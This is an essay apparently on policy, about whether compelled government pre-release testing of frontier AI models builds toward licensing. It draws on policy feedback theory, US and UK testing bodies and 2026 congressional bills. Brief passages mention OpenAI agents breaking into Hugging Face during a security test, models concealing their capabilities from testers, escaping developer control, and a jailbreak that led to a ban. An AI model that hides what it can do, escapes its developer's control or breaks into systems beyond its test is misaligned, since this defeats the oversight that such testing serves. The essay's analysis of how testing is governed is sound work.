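# Does mandatory AI testing lead to licensing? How testing institutions shape later AI law

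## Testing without a veto, and how one policy shapes the next

In a government pre-release test, public officials examine an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it. They want to learn what the model can do that might cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks. They mostly test frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Lawmakers usually define these by the computation used to train them or by the size of the developer. Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had become CAISSI by November 2026.

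Neither body has the legal power to stop a release. Under some proposals, developers would have to let officials test their models but could then decide for themselves what to do. Whether such a rule is worth having depends partly on what the tests find and partly on how the rule shapes later policy. Under a testing law, the government hires people and collects records, and companies acquire an arrangement that they may want to defend or get rid of. These changes can affect whether the legislature later requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

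### What happens in a test

President Donald Trump set up the American testing procedure on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tasks for scoring a model's ability in cyberattack and cyberdefence, and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision while preparing a model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets it. The next to get access are "trusted partners", chosen jointly by the developer and the government. The stated purpose of their early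 access is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The choice of who does each of these jobs matters later. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu would use research centres that already work for the Pentagon under contract, such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, and would have the government's standards institute publish the criteria for trusted partners. The reform has a technical purpose, but it would also give several large organisations a permanent place in the testing of AI models, which they would presumably not want to lose.

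A test result does not stop anything by itself. The law surrounding the test determines what officials can do about an alarming result.

### Three regimes

Under voluntary access, a developer chooses to let the government test a model and can later withdraw that access. Compelled testing legally requires the developer to let the government test the model before release, but does not give the government power to block the release. Under licensing, a developer needs a public authority's permission to release a model or keep it in use.

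| Regime | Can the developer refuse the test? | Can the government stop the release? | What officials can do with an alarming result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Yes | No | Warn the developer, tell ministers, perhaps publish; the developer may stay away next time |
| Compelled testing | No | No | The same, but the developer must come back with its next model |
| Licensing | Only by giving up the release | Yes | Withhold permission until the developer has dealt with the problem |

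Mandatory testing without a veto still lets a developer release a model right after a bad result, but it makes the testing body less dependent on the developer. A testing body that relies on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, which gives it a reason to keep embarrassing results quiet. A legal duty to allow testing weakens that reason, but does not remove it if the testers still rely on the developer's engineers to explain the system.

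A fourth arrangement is often called licensing, but it lets developers release a model unless the government blocks it as dangerous, whereas licensing requires approval first. The three main frontier AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026, none of which had passed, include both arrangements. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would create a system of compelled testing without a veto.

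In December 2026, giving government testers access to AI models was legally voluntary in both Britain and the United States. AISI depends on companies' willingness to share, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that it might not get the companies' next models. Washington had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the British but dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Order 14409 makes the American framework voluntary, and the White House's later accord with the frontier developers is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted.

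American practice is harder to classify than American law. Within two weeks of the order, the federal government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted entities. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials now chose who got new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases.

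Several observers call this licensing in all but name, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and Conner in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The phrase fits what a company experiences when it holds back a product at the government's request, but it fits the legal position less well. A licensing authority ordinarily has criteria that applicants can read. The administration had still not released its framework in September, a month after finalising it, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the framework remained unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

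Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading it as a basis for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and national security journal, the president could not have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and courts would quickly stop an attempt. The informal arrangement therefore lasts only until the companies stop cooperating or someone sues. Its supporters would need legislation to make it last, and one policy can shape the politics of passing the next.

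### New policies, new politics

Policy results from party competition and lobbying, but it also shapes the politics that follow. In *Politics, Pressures and the Tariff*, a 1935 study of trade protection, the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". Once a tariff is in place, firms emerge that depend on it and will fight to keep it. Political scientists now call the effect of an existing policy on the politics of later policy "policy feedback".

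Paul Pierson's 1993 essay *When Effect Becomes Cause* is the most influential treatment of the idea. It describes two ways a policy can affect later politics. Resource effects come from what the policy provides, such as money, skills, time, an agency budget or a reason to form an organisation, all of which people can use politically. Interpretive effects come from the views people form by living under the policy about what the problem is, whose job it is to deal with it, and who deserves what.

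The standard example is Social Security, the US public pension that Congress created in 1935. Andrea Louise Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traces how it changed the political life of older Americans through resource effects. The pension raised their incomes and gave them free time by letting them retire, and people with money and time vote and write to their representatives more. It also turned old people into a group with a common interest and a recognisable name, and parties began to court them as a bloc. The American Association of Retired Persons grew alongside the programme and became one of the strongest lobbies in the country.

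The interpretive effect came from funding the pension through contributions from workers' wages. Franklin Roosevelt expected contributors to feel they had earned their benefits, and thought this would make the programme impossible to dismantle. Contributors did come to feel that way, and a politician who proposes a cut faces people who believe the government is about to take something they have paid for.

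The role of Social Security's officials is less well known, and perhaps closer to the case of AI testing. In its first years Social Security had few pensioners to defend it and faced opponents inside and outside government. Martha Derthick's history of the programme (1979) shows how its administrators protected it from cutbacks during the Second World War. Afterwards they steered the advisory councils that periodically reviewed it, and lobbied presidents and Congress to expand it, including through Medicare, the health insurance programme for the elderly that Congress passed in 1965. A policy's constituency is a group that gains from it and acts politically to keep or extend it. At first, Social Security's constituency was mostly the agency itself.

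It is unclear how much of this the policy caused. Older Americans might have become more active anyway as they grew healthier and better educated, and a country that already cared about its old people would both create a pension and later extend it. Later researchers have tried to address this problem by following the same people before and after a change, or by comparing places that adopted a programme at different times, with mixed results. When Congress added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare in 2003 and delivered it through private insurers, Campbell and Kimberly Morgan compared surveys from before and after. They found that pensioners who got the new private cover had become no keener on the reform, or on similar reforms elsewhere, than those who stayed with the government programme alone. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) likewise stresses that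 many conditions must be met together before a policy entrenches itself, and that some policies instead create opposition to their own continuation (self-undermining feedback).

AI testing also differs from a pension in that it pays the public nothing, and people who are safer because officials tested a model will probably never know it. A mass movement in defence of the testing body is therefore unlikely. If there are resource effects, they will fall on a small number of organisations: the testing body and its staff, the contractors and auditors who get work from it, and the developers who must deal with it. Groups this small can still be effective, particularly on technical matters that voters do not follow, but the outcome depends a good deal on which of them organises.

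The interpretive effects could reach further. The benchmark in Order 14409 measures only cyber capabilities. If a new model's cyber score is the only official news about it for some years, legislators and journalists may come to equate dangerous AI with hacking. Legislators may then write a law that covers hacking but leaves out other risks, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to escape its developer's control. Whoever designs the first test therefore has some influence over which risks a later licence would address.

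### Why some policies become hard to reverse

Feedback can become strong enough to close off, in practice, options that were once open. Social scientists call this path dependence. An early choice makes every alternative harder to adopt, so the choice persists even if few people would make it again from scratch. Pierson took this argument from economics, particularly from the economic historian Douglass North, and it has four parts.

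One is set-up cost. A government that has paid for buildings, computer systems and legislation does not get the money back by scrapping them, and the replacement needs its own. The problem is acute in pensions because today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Switching to individual savings would require one generation to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. Pierson found that such commitments left the Reagan administration very little room to change Social Security, though it had come to office wanting to shrink the welfare state.

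Another is learning. People get better at working within an arrangement the longer it lasts, and that skill is often of little use elsewhere. An official who has spent five years on one benchmark knows its quirks, and so do the engineers who prepare models for it.

Coordination matters because how useful an arrangement is to each participant can depend on how many others use it. If insurers, foreign governments and large customers all ask for the same test report, a developer benefits from producing it, and a rival test will struggle to attract users, however good it is.

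The last part is adapted expectations. People plan on the assumption that the arrangement will continue, and their plans help it continue. In a small example from the first weeks of Order 14409, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the government's access period of up to 30 days. Participation was voluntary, and the framework did not yet exist. A company that follows such advice will arrange its engineering and marketing around the test before anyone requires it to.

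Path dependence favours the arrangement that people have invested in, whether or not that leads to expansion. Investment in secure facilities and skilled evaluators reduces the extra cost of licensing, because a licensing authority could take them over. But if people have invested in a routine that suits everyone because the results have no consequences, licensing looks like an expensive disruption. The same few years of testing might produce some of both kinds of investment, and optimists and pessimists disagree largely about the proportions.

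### Layering, drift, conversion and displacement

An institution can change without being repealed and replaced. Political scientists distinguish four ways that institutions change, and a testing regime could change in any of them.

Layering means adding a new policy on top of an old one, which changes how the old one works. In 1974 Congress created individual retirement accounts, which give private savings a tax advantage, and left Social Security in place. Nobody lost a benefit, but some Americans came to have a growing share of their old-age income outside the public programme. For AI testing, the obvious layer would be a short statute that keeps the testing body as it is and gives a minister the power to act on its findings.

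Drift happens when rules stay the same but their effect changes because circumstances do. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) uses the standard example of the US federal minimum wage. It does not rise with inflation, so it loses value every year that Congress does nothing, and those who want it lower need only block an update. Galvin and Hacker mention a case closer to AI testing, in which a regulatory agency keeps the same number of inspectors while the activity it regulates grows. A testing law would be very vulnerable to drift. If it defined frontier models by a fixed amount of training computation, and developers learned to get the same abilities out of less, dangerous models would fall below the threshold.

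In conversion, political actors turn an existing institution to new purposes. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade". As Hacker and colleagues recount, corporations then persuaded the federal courts that union organising restrained trade, and the act became a weapon against labour even though its text had not changed. A testing body whose founding document uses broad terms such as security or standards can likewise end up serving whatever its current superiors care about.

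Displacement happens when one institution replaces another. In 1996 Congress replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which had paid cash to poor families since the 1930s, with a programme of fixed grants to the states that had work requirements and time limits. Displacement would happen in AI if a licensing authority took over from a testing body and closed it. It could also go the other way, with a private auditing scheme replacing government testers.

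Of the four, drift may be the one to watch, because it takes no effort. Galvin and Hacker study how it affects later politics in four American cases. As a policy fails more visibly, its original backers have to adapt, and new groups form around the people it hurts. But the old policy is still in force, so both kinds of group have to work around it with second-best measures, which bring problems of their own. Drift ended in major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. Galvin and Hacker picked the cases to get this variety, so the even split doesn't show how likely drift is to end in legislation. The cases do show that an outdated rule can obstruct change for decades, and that it can also build up the pressure that finally removes it.

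### Two forecasts

What, then, should one expect from compelled testing? There are two serious answers, and they draw on the same theory.

First, testing builds the capacity that licensing needs. A regulator cannot sensibly refuse a licence to a dangerous model without some way to tell that it is dangerous, and officials who have never handled an unreleased model cannot write a credible test for one. A legislature that wanted licensing but had no testing body would have to create the tests and the power to act on them at the same time, in a hurry, and against the objection that the government does not know what it is doing. If a working testing body already existed, that objection would be much weaker, and the legislature would only have to attach a legal consequence to the test results.

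Commentators made versions of this forecast about the voluntary American framework as soon as it appeared. Skadden thought it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it voluntary in form but pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" that came with it. The fullest statement is in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. It observes that the order rules out "an FDA for AI", a regulator that could keep models off the market as the US Food and Drug Administration can with drugs, but that the same section provides the basis for one by including a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Law firms have some interest in telling clients that more regulation may be coming, and all of these comments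 are early readings of a text. The forecast depends on the following causal links.

1. Capacity: a steady supply of models to test leads the government to hire staff and build equipment and methods, and these are of a kind that a licensing authority could use.
2. Information: the tests leave a record of what models could do before release, including cases in which a developer went ahead in spite of a warning, and this record reaches the people who write laws.
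3. Constituencies: auditors and contractors want more of the work, and developers that already bear the cost of testing want to see it imposed on their rivals, with teeth.
4. The testing body's own interests: its staff grow tired of giving warnings that a company may ignore, and ask for the power to stop a release.
5. Independence: the body's political superiors leave it alone for long enough, and with enough of its original purpose, for the other links to form.
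6. Legislation: when an incident or an election opens an opportunity, legislators reach for the body that already exists and layer a veto on top of it.

On the second forecast, testing makes licensing less likely than it would have been with no testing law. Passing a testing law relieves the pressure on a government to do something about AI. At the next scare, ministers can truthfully say that experts examine every frontier model before release, which sounds as if the government is in control. Legislators have limited time and turn to other subjects. Developers find that they can tolerate a test that cannot block a release, and they have a strong reason to praise it because it is their best argument against a regulator with the power to block releases.

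Hashim (2026) made an argument of this kind in October, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, about a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could close a policy window that then seemed wide open. The argument is about weak AI statutes in general, and some of its force comes from provisions in that draft, but the mechanism also applies to a testing law with no veto.

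1. Relief: the existence of tests satisfies enough of the public and enough legislators that the demand for stronger rules falls.
2. The wrong capacity: officials become skilled at measuring models and gain no practice in what a licensing authority does all day, such as setting legal standards, deciding contested cases and defending the decisions in court.
3. Closed records: results stay between the testing body and the developer, and outsiders learn only that a test took place, which many will take for a pass.
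4. Defenders: developers, and auditors whose fees come from developers, organise to keep the present arrangement and oppose anything stricter.
5. A cautious testing body: its leaders see that a veto would bring lawsuits, lobbying and blame for whatever they let through, and they prefer to remain scientific advisers.
6. Redirection: a new government converts the body to other ends, and it has neither the statute nor the allies to resist.
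7. Drift: models change faster than the testing law does, and the defenders block its revision.

Each forecast could be right about some steps and wrong about others. If a testing body builds strong capacity but keeps all its results secret, the first forecast is right about capacity and the second about secrecy. Some steps also matter more than others. If relief is strong, the quality of the staff hardly matters, because nobody will be asking for the work they could do.

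I suspect much of the disagreement would go away if we knew whether a weak law uses up the political pressure for AI rules. On the second forecast it does, and the pressure takes years to build again. That is a reasonable description of many regulatory issues, where a disaster brings a burst of attention and then silence. On the first forecast, new models and new incidents keep renewing the pressure, whatever the legislature did last year. In that case a weak law gives legislators a few quiet months, and the testing body is better prepared when the next incident happens.

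The American record from June to December 2026 is consistent with the flow, but it is weak evidence of feedback. A voluntary order in June did not end the demand for legislation, and Hashim and colleagues describe a shift within a few months from vague calls for action on AI to detailed bills with a power to block. However, the same outside cause can produce both an earlier policy and a later one. Alarm at what the new models could do would explain the order, the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, and the bills, even if the testing framework had no influence on what Congress did next.

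The bills give some reason to doubt the capacity link in particular. The order assigns the benchmark and the decisive judgement to the NSA and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. All three bills, however, would put the new regulator in Commerce. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent verification organizations, which are government-licensed private auditors. Only the SAFE AI Act would rely on government evaluators. So if Congress had adopted the one bill that requires approval before every release, the licensing regime would have taken over rather little of what the executive had built since June.

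## Staff, skills and money: what testing builds and what licensing needs

A licensing authority could benefit from earlier testing even if the law that created it closed the testing body, because the authority could hire people who already know how to test models. But this requires that the testers have learned what the authority needs to know, that enough of them are available, and that lawmakers want to use them.

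### Measuring a model and judging an application

Testers begin by designing evaluations. To learn whether a model could help someone break into a water company's computers, for example, they build an imitation network, since they can't try it on a real company. They also decide what will count as a break-in and find out how long a skilled person would need without the model. Testers have to keep building harder tests, because once every new model can break into the imitation network, the test no longer separates the more dangerous models from the rest.

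They then have to get the best performance they can from the model, which specialists call eliciting its capabilities. A model can fail a task because the testers worded the request badly, gave it the wrong tools or stopped it too early. It may also refuse because its developer trained it to, although a determined attacker might find a way round the refusal. So testers try many prompts, write supporting software and allow more computing time. These methods can show that a model is able to do a task, but they can't prove that it is unable to.

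All this has to happen on secure computers, because thieves and foreign spies would like a copy of an unreleased model, and a model that is good at hacking can do damage during the test. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to cover the containment of models. The month before, OpenAI agents in a security test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

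A licensing authority also needs these skills, or the ability to hire people who have them. But its staff would spend much of their time on legal work that testers never do. For example, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would give the secretary of commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The secretary could issue an order based on a preliminary view of the evidence, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding.

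Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. A developer that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. This procedure is for rare emergencies, but a licensing authority would need something similar for every application it refused, and competitors or campaign groups might challenge the ones it granted.

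Testers have little practice at justifying licensing decisions. They can report that a model broke into seven of ten simulated networks. To refuse a licence on that basis, an official must show that seven is too many and that a rival's model with the same score got the same treatment. The legal standard may also cover things that nobody tested. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has adequately addressed catastrophic risk when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A cyber benchmark provides evidence about only part of the risk and none about the benefits.

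A licensing authority could use a testing body's evaluation methods, elicitation skills and secure laboratories almost unchanged. Its records would need to be stricter than the notes that may satisfy a fellow tester, because a court will want to know exactly which version of the model the tester used and whether the developer changed it afterwards. Inspection skills would carry over in part. An evaluator who has worked with a company's engineers knows where to look, but an inspector must also know what to do when the company refuses to hand something over. Writing binding rules, deciding contested applications and setting penalties would all be new.

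However, governments already employ many people who can do those things. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, licenses exports of sensitive technology and penalises firms that break the rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the skill federal agencies have built up over decades in writing complicated regulations is perhaps the most important advantage a federal AI law would have over state laws. A new authority could recruit experienced lawyers from within the department, but it would find it much harder to recruit people who can tell whether a model is concealing what it can do. Testing builds this scarcer skill, so the complaint that it builds the wrong capacity is only partly right.

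The lawyers and the testers would still need time to learn to work together. Bullock argues that Washington cannot build the ability to regulate something this complex in days or even months, and should start before the need arises. Bullock wants officials to get practice in writing and administering rules, among other things. CAISI gets almost no practice with rules because it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator. A law that only required testing could leave CAISI in much the same position. Congress could change that by giving the testers a modest rule to administer, such as one specifying what a developer must hand over before a test and in what form.

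### Money, pay and people leaving

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest is one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. A two-year loan is a poor way to fund permanent jobs. In mid-2026, AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which would be just under $90 million.

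| Testing body | Period | Money per year |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, actual | 2026 | About $15m |
| AISI, estimated from Transformer's ratio | Mid-2026 | Just under $90m |
| CAISI under the AI Security and Innovation Act, proposed | 2027–2032 | $20m |
| CAISI under the draft Great American AI Act, proposed | 2027–2029 | $100m |

The difference in resources seems to affect what each institute finds. The safety reports that OpenAI published on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. This is a rough measure, because CAISI may have shared findings privately. Transformer also notes that many people rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington, so its problem may be that it has too few of them.

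Congress has tried to give it more. Republican representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, and the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, the obstacle was a House rule that stops a bill from allocating more to an agency than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million for CAISI. The science committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill.

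Even the $20 million would only be permission to spend, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte admitted that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The amount is hard to estimate while no law specifies how many models CAISI must test or how thoroughly. A testing mandate would help, since officials could count the expected releases, estimate the cost of each test and ask for the total.

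A larger budget will attract few evaluators unless the pay rules also change. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, and the leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that. The draft Great American AI Act, a much broader proposal from Obernolte and Trahan, would let CAISI pay technical experts above the scale. The AI Security and Innovation Act would instead cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove the cap, but withdrew it too.

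CAISI has also had trouble keeping staff. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety in mid-2026 and has since left. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that the administration was planning to transfer three of CAISI's senior officials. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the agency had no permanent leader by November. In an office this small, each departure removes a noticeable share of its knowledge. Much of that knowledge, such as which tricks got the last model to perform better or which developer's figures need checking, is not in any manual.

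Staff departures do not always destroy testing capacity, though. If former evaluators join private auditors, regulators can still use their experience under a later law that relies on those auditors. The public loses more when evaluators join a developer, because the developer then understands the tests better than the officials who run them.

### What happens when the testers are late

Suppose a law requires developers to submit every frontier model for testing, but lets them release it after four weeks even if the testers have not finished. Four weeks is close to the 30-day maximum in Order 14409. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

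The testing body has 20 evaluators. Each test takes 24 person-weeks, which is the work of six people for four weeks. If everyone works 46 weeks a year, the office has

20 × 46 = 920 person-weeks a year.

Dividing by 24 gives 38 tests, with a little time left over. That would sound generous to legislators reviewing the budget, since there are about five frontier developers to cover.

But releases do not arrive evenly. Developers watch each other, and one company's launch can bring forward another's. If four models arrive in the same four-week month, the testers need

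4 × 24 = 96 person-weeks,

and they have only 20 × 4 = 80. They can finish three tests, which take 72 person-weeks, and have 8 left for the fourth model, a third of what it needs. That model goes out without a proper test, and its developer has fully obeyed the law.

The testers could instead spend 20 person-weeks on each of the four models, but every test would then be incomplete. This may be worse, because a hurried test that finds nothing can look very much like a thorough one.

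The office would need 24 evaluators to cover that one month, or 30 if five developers released at once, even if it had little to do for the rest of the year. Departures also do more damage than the annual average suggests. If two of the 20 evaluators leave, the other 18 can still complete three tests in the month, but if three leave, the remaining 17 can complete only two.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The requirement would have real force only once CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. A testing law could therefore weaken through drift if a later Congress held the budget steady while developers released more models or each model took longer to test.

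The deadline also affects who lobbies for the testers' budget. A developer that can release an untested model on day 29 loses nothing when the office is short of staff, but one that has to wait for the test has a reason to want more evaluators. American drug companies have to wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in 1992 they accepted a law under which they pay fees so that the FDA can hire more reviewers and decide faster.

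So the capacity forecast may have the order partly backwards, because a power to withhold permission can itself create the demand that gets capacity funded. A testing law could have some of the same effect if it made developers wait for the test result, though not for approval. The law would then need to limit the wait, because an office that never finished its tests would in practice have a veto.

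### Which office the bills would use

Officials can become skilled at testing without anyone making much use of that skill. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before government restrictions took the model offline in June, but the evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Members of Congress also had a chance to build on CAISI when they wrote the 2026 bills.

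The draft Great American AI Act would have built most directly on CAISI. As Bullock explains, it would have moved CAISI out of NIST, kept it within the Commerce Department and put it in charge of licensing private auditors for AI developers. CAISI would have written the rules on auditors' independence and the minimum content of an audit. Its staff would have gone from testing models to supervising auditors, with $100 million a year for the work.

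In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on the 23rd with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill no longer mentions CAISI. It would instead give the powers over rules and auditors to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the secretary of commerce would appoint. The bill creates this post in a single sentence in its definitions. None of its nine sections sets up an office for the under secretary, authorises a budget for one or provides special powers to hire technical staff.

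This official would nevertheless have 180 days from the bill's enactment to issue three sets of regulations. One would set minimum requirements for the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Another would govern the licensing of auditors, and the third would define when a change to a model or to a developer's safety framework is large enough to trigger new duties. A federal agency ordinarily has to publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider comments before issuing the final version. An office that started with no staff would struggle to do that three times in six months.

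The July bill would leave private auditors to assess developers, but the government would still need people who understand testing. Before licensing an auditor, the under secretary would have to find that every element of its plan was adequate, including its benchmarks and methods. If technical change made those methods obsolete, the under secretary would have to revoke the licence. An official would probably need advice from people who have tested models to judge either question.

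The government would also need them in an emergency. If an auditor reported an imminent catastrophic risk and the secretary issued a provisional order, the government would have 45 days to gather evidence for a final order. In the illustrative office above, six evaluators could repeat a test in four weeks if they stopped all other work.

Hashim and colleagues describe a new regulator under both the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised version of the bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Neither proposal therefore seems to build directly on CAISI.

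Under the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, government evaluators would test models even before the developer used them internally. Hashim and colleagues also refer to a new regulator here, but they name CAISI as the body that could limit how fast a developer's models improve and set a required level of human oversight. The bill therefore appears to make the existing testing body at least partly a regulator. It would make the most use of what CAISI's staff have learned, and it would probably need the most staff. Placing just four evaluators in each of five companies would take all 20 people in the illustrative office.

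The debate over these bills has focused much more on the regulator's powers than on its staff. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' powers without mentioning budgets or hiring. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promised civil penalties and emergency powers when they published its outline in November, but their announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) doesn't mention staff or money either.

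Lawmakers could also find technical capacity outside CAISI. An earlier bill would have put compulsory testing in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers that refused to take part would have faced a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Transformer reported that some members of the House science committee had considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State because they worried that the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could supply some of the secure computing that CAISI would otherwise have to build.

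None of these bills was law in early December 2026. Subramanyam had pushed for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act in September. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

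The bills are poor evidence of what Congress would do with a strong testing body, because CAISI was small, had no basis in statute and was losing senior people while members were writing the bills. If the FRONTIER Act left CAISI out because it looked weak, a testing body with AISI's budget might have been included. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Congress could also reasonably set an earlier date if a testing body had already hired the evaluators.

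## Test results as evidence for later law: who holds them and who sees them

Besides training evaluators, each test adds to the records of what AI models could do and when. A legislature could use these records to decide whether to create a licensing authority, and the authority could use them to set its thresholds. Both uses depend on who may read the records and for what purposes.

### From the access agreement to publication

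The developer and the testing body first agree on terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, but the public knows little else about them. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the three new ones from its website that month without explanation. If an agreement allowed officials to use a result only to advise the developer, a licensing authority that later inherited CAISI's files might have no right to rely on that result. If testing were mandatory, legislators could settle the question in the statute instead of leaving each company to negotiate it.

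The developer supplies a particular version of the model for testing. In July 2026 the British and American institutes compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading American models. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure the most those models could do (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The public versions have those safeguards on, so a score without them overstates what an ordinary customer can get from the product, though it is a fair guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy. If the record doesn't specify which version was tested, a developer can later dispute what the score means.

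The evaluation produces prompts, transcripts and a result for every attempted task. The testing body normally holds these, though a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep a log too. Other people mostly receive a summary. In the July test, for instance, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and the best American models averaged 28.5. A licensing authority that inherited only those averages could not check them or find out which steps had stopped the weaker model.

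The developer usually gets the results next and can fix the problems the testers found. It also decides how much of the results to include in its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. Under the classified process in the June executive order, a developer might not see the results at all, because the NSA director decides when to share them.

Inside the government, only officials with a security clearance and a reason to see a classified result can read it. They can't quote it in a public hearing or in the published reasons for a rule. If a developer challenged the refusal of a licence, a court could examine secret evidence, but the developer might never see the full case against it.

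The June ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models was an early example of this. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of 3 August, five Democrats complained that the Commerce Department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It then spent 18 days negotiating with the department in private. The senators asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. A licensing authority would need to make the same distinction, but the June decision left no public reasoning it could use.

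Publication comes last, if at all. In the United States the testing body's political superiors have controlled it.

### Comparing models across years

A single test score is of little use to officials unless they can compare it with earlier models' scores on the same scale, which takes years of records.

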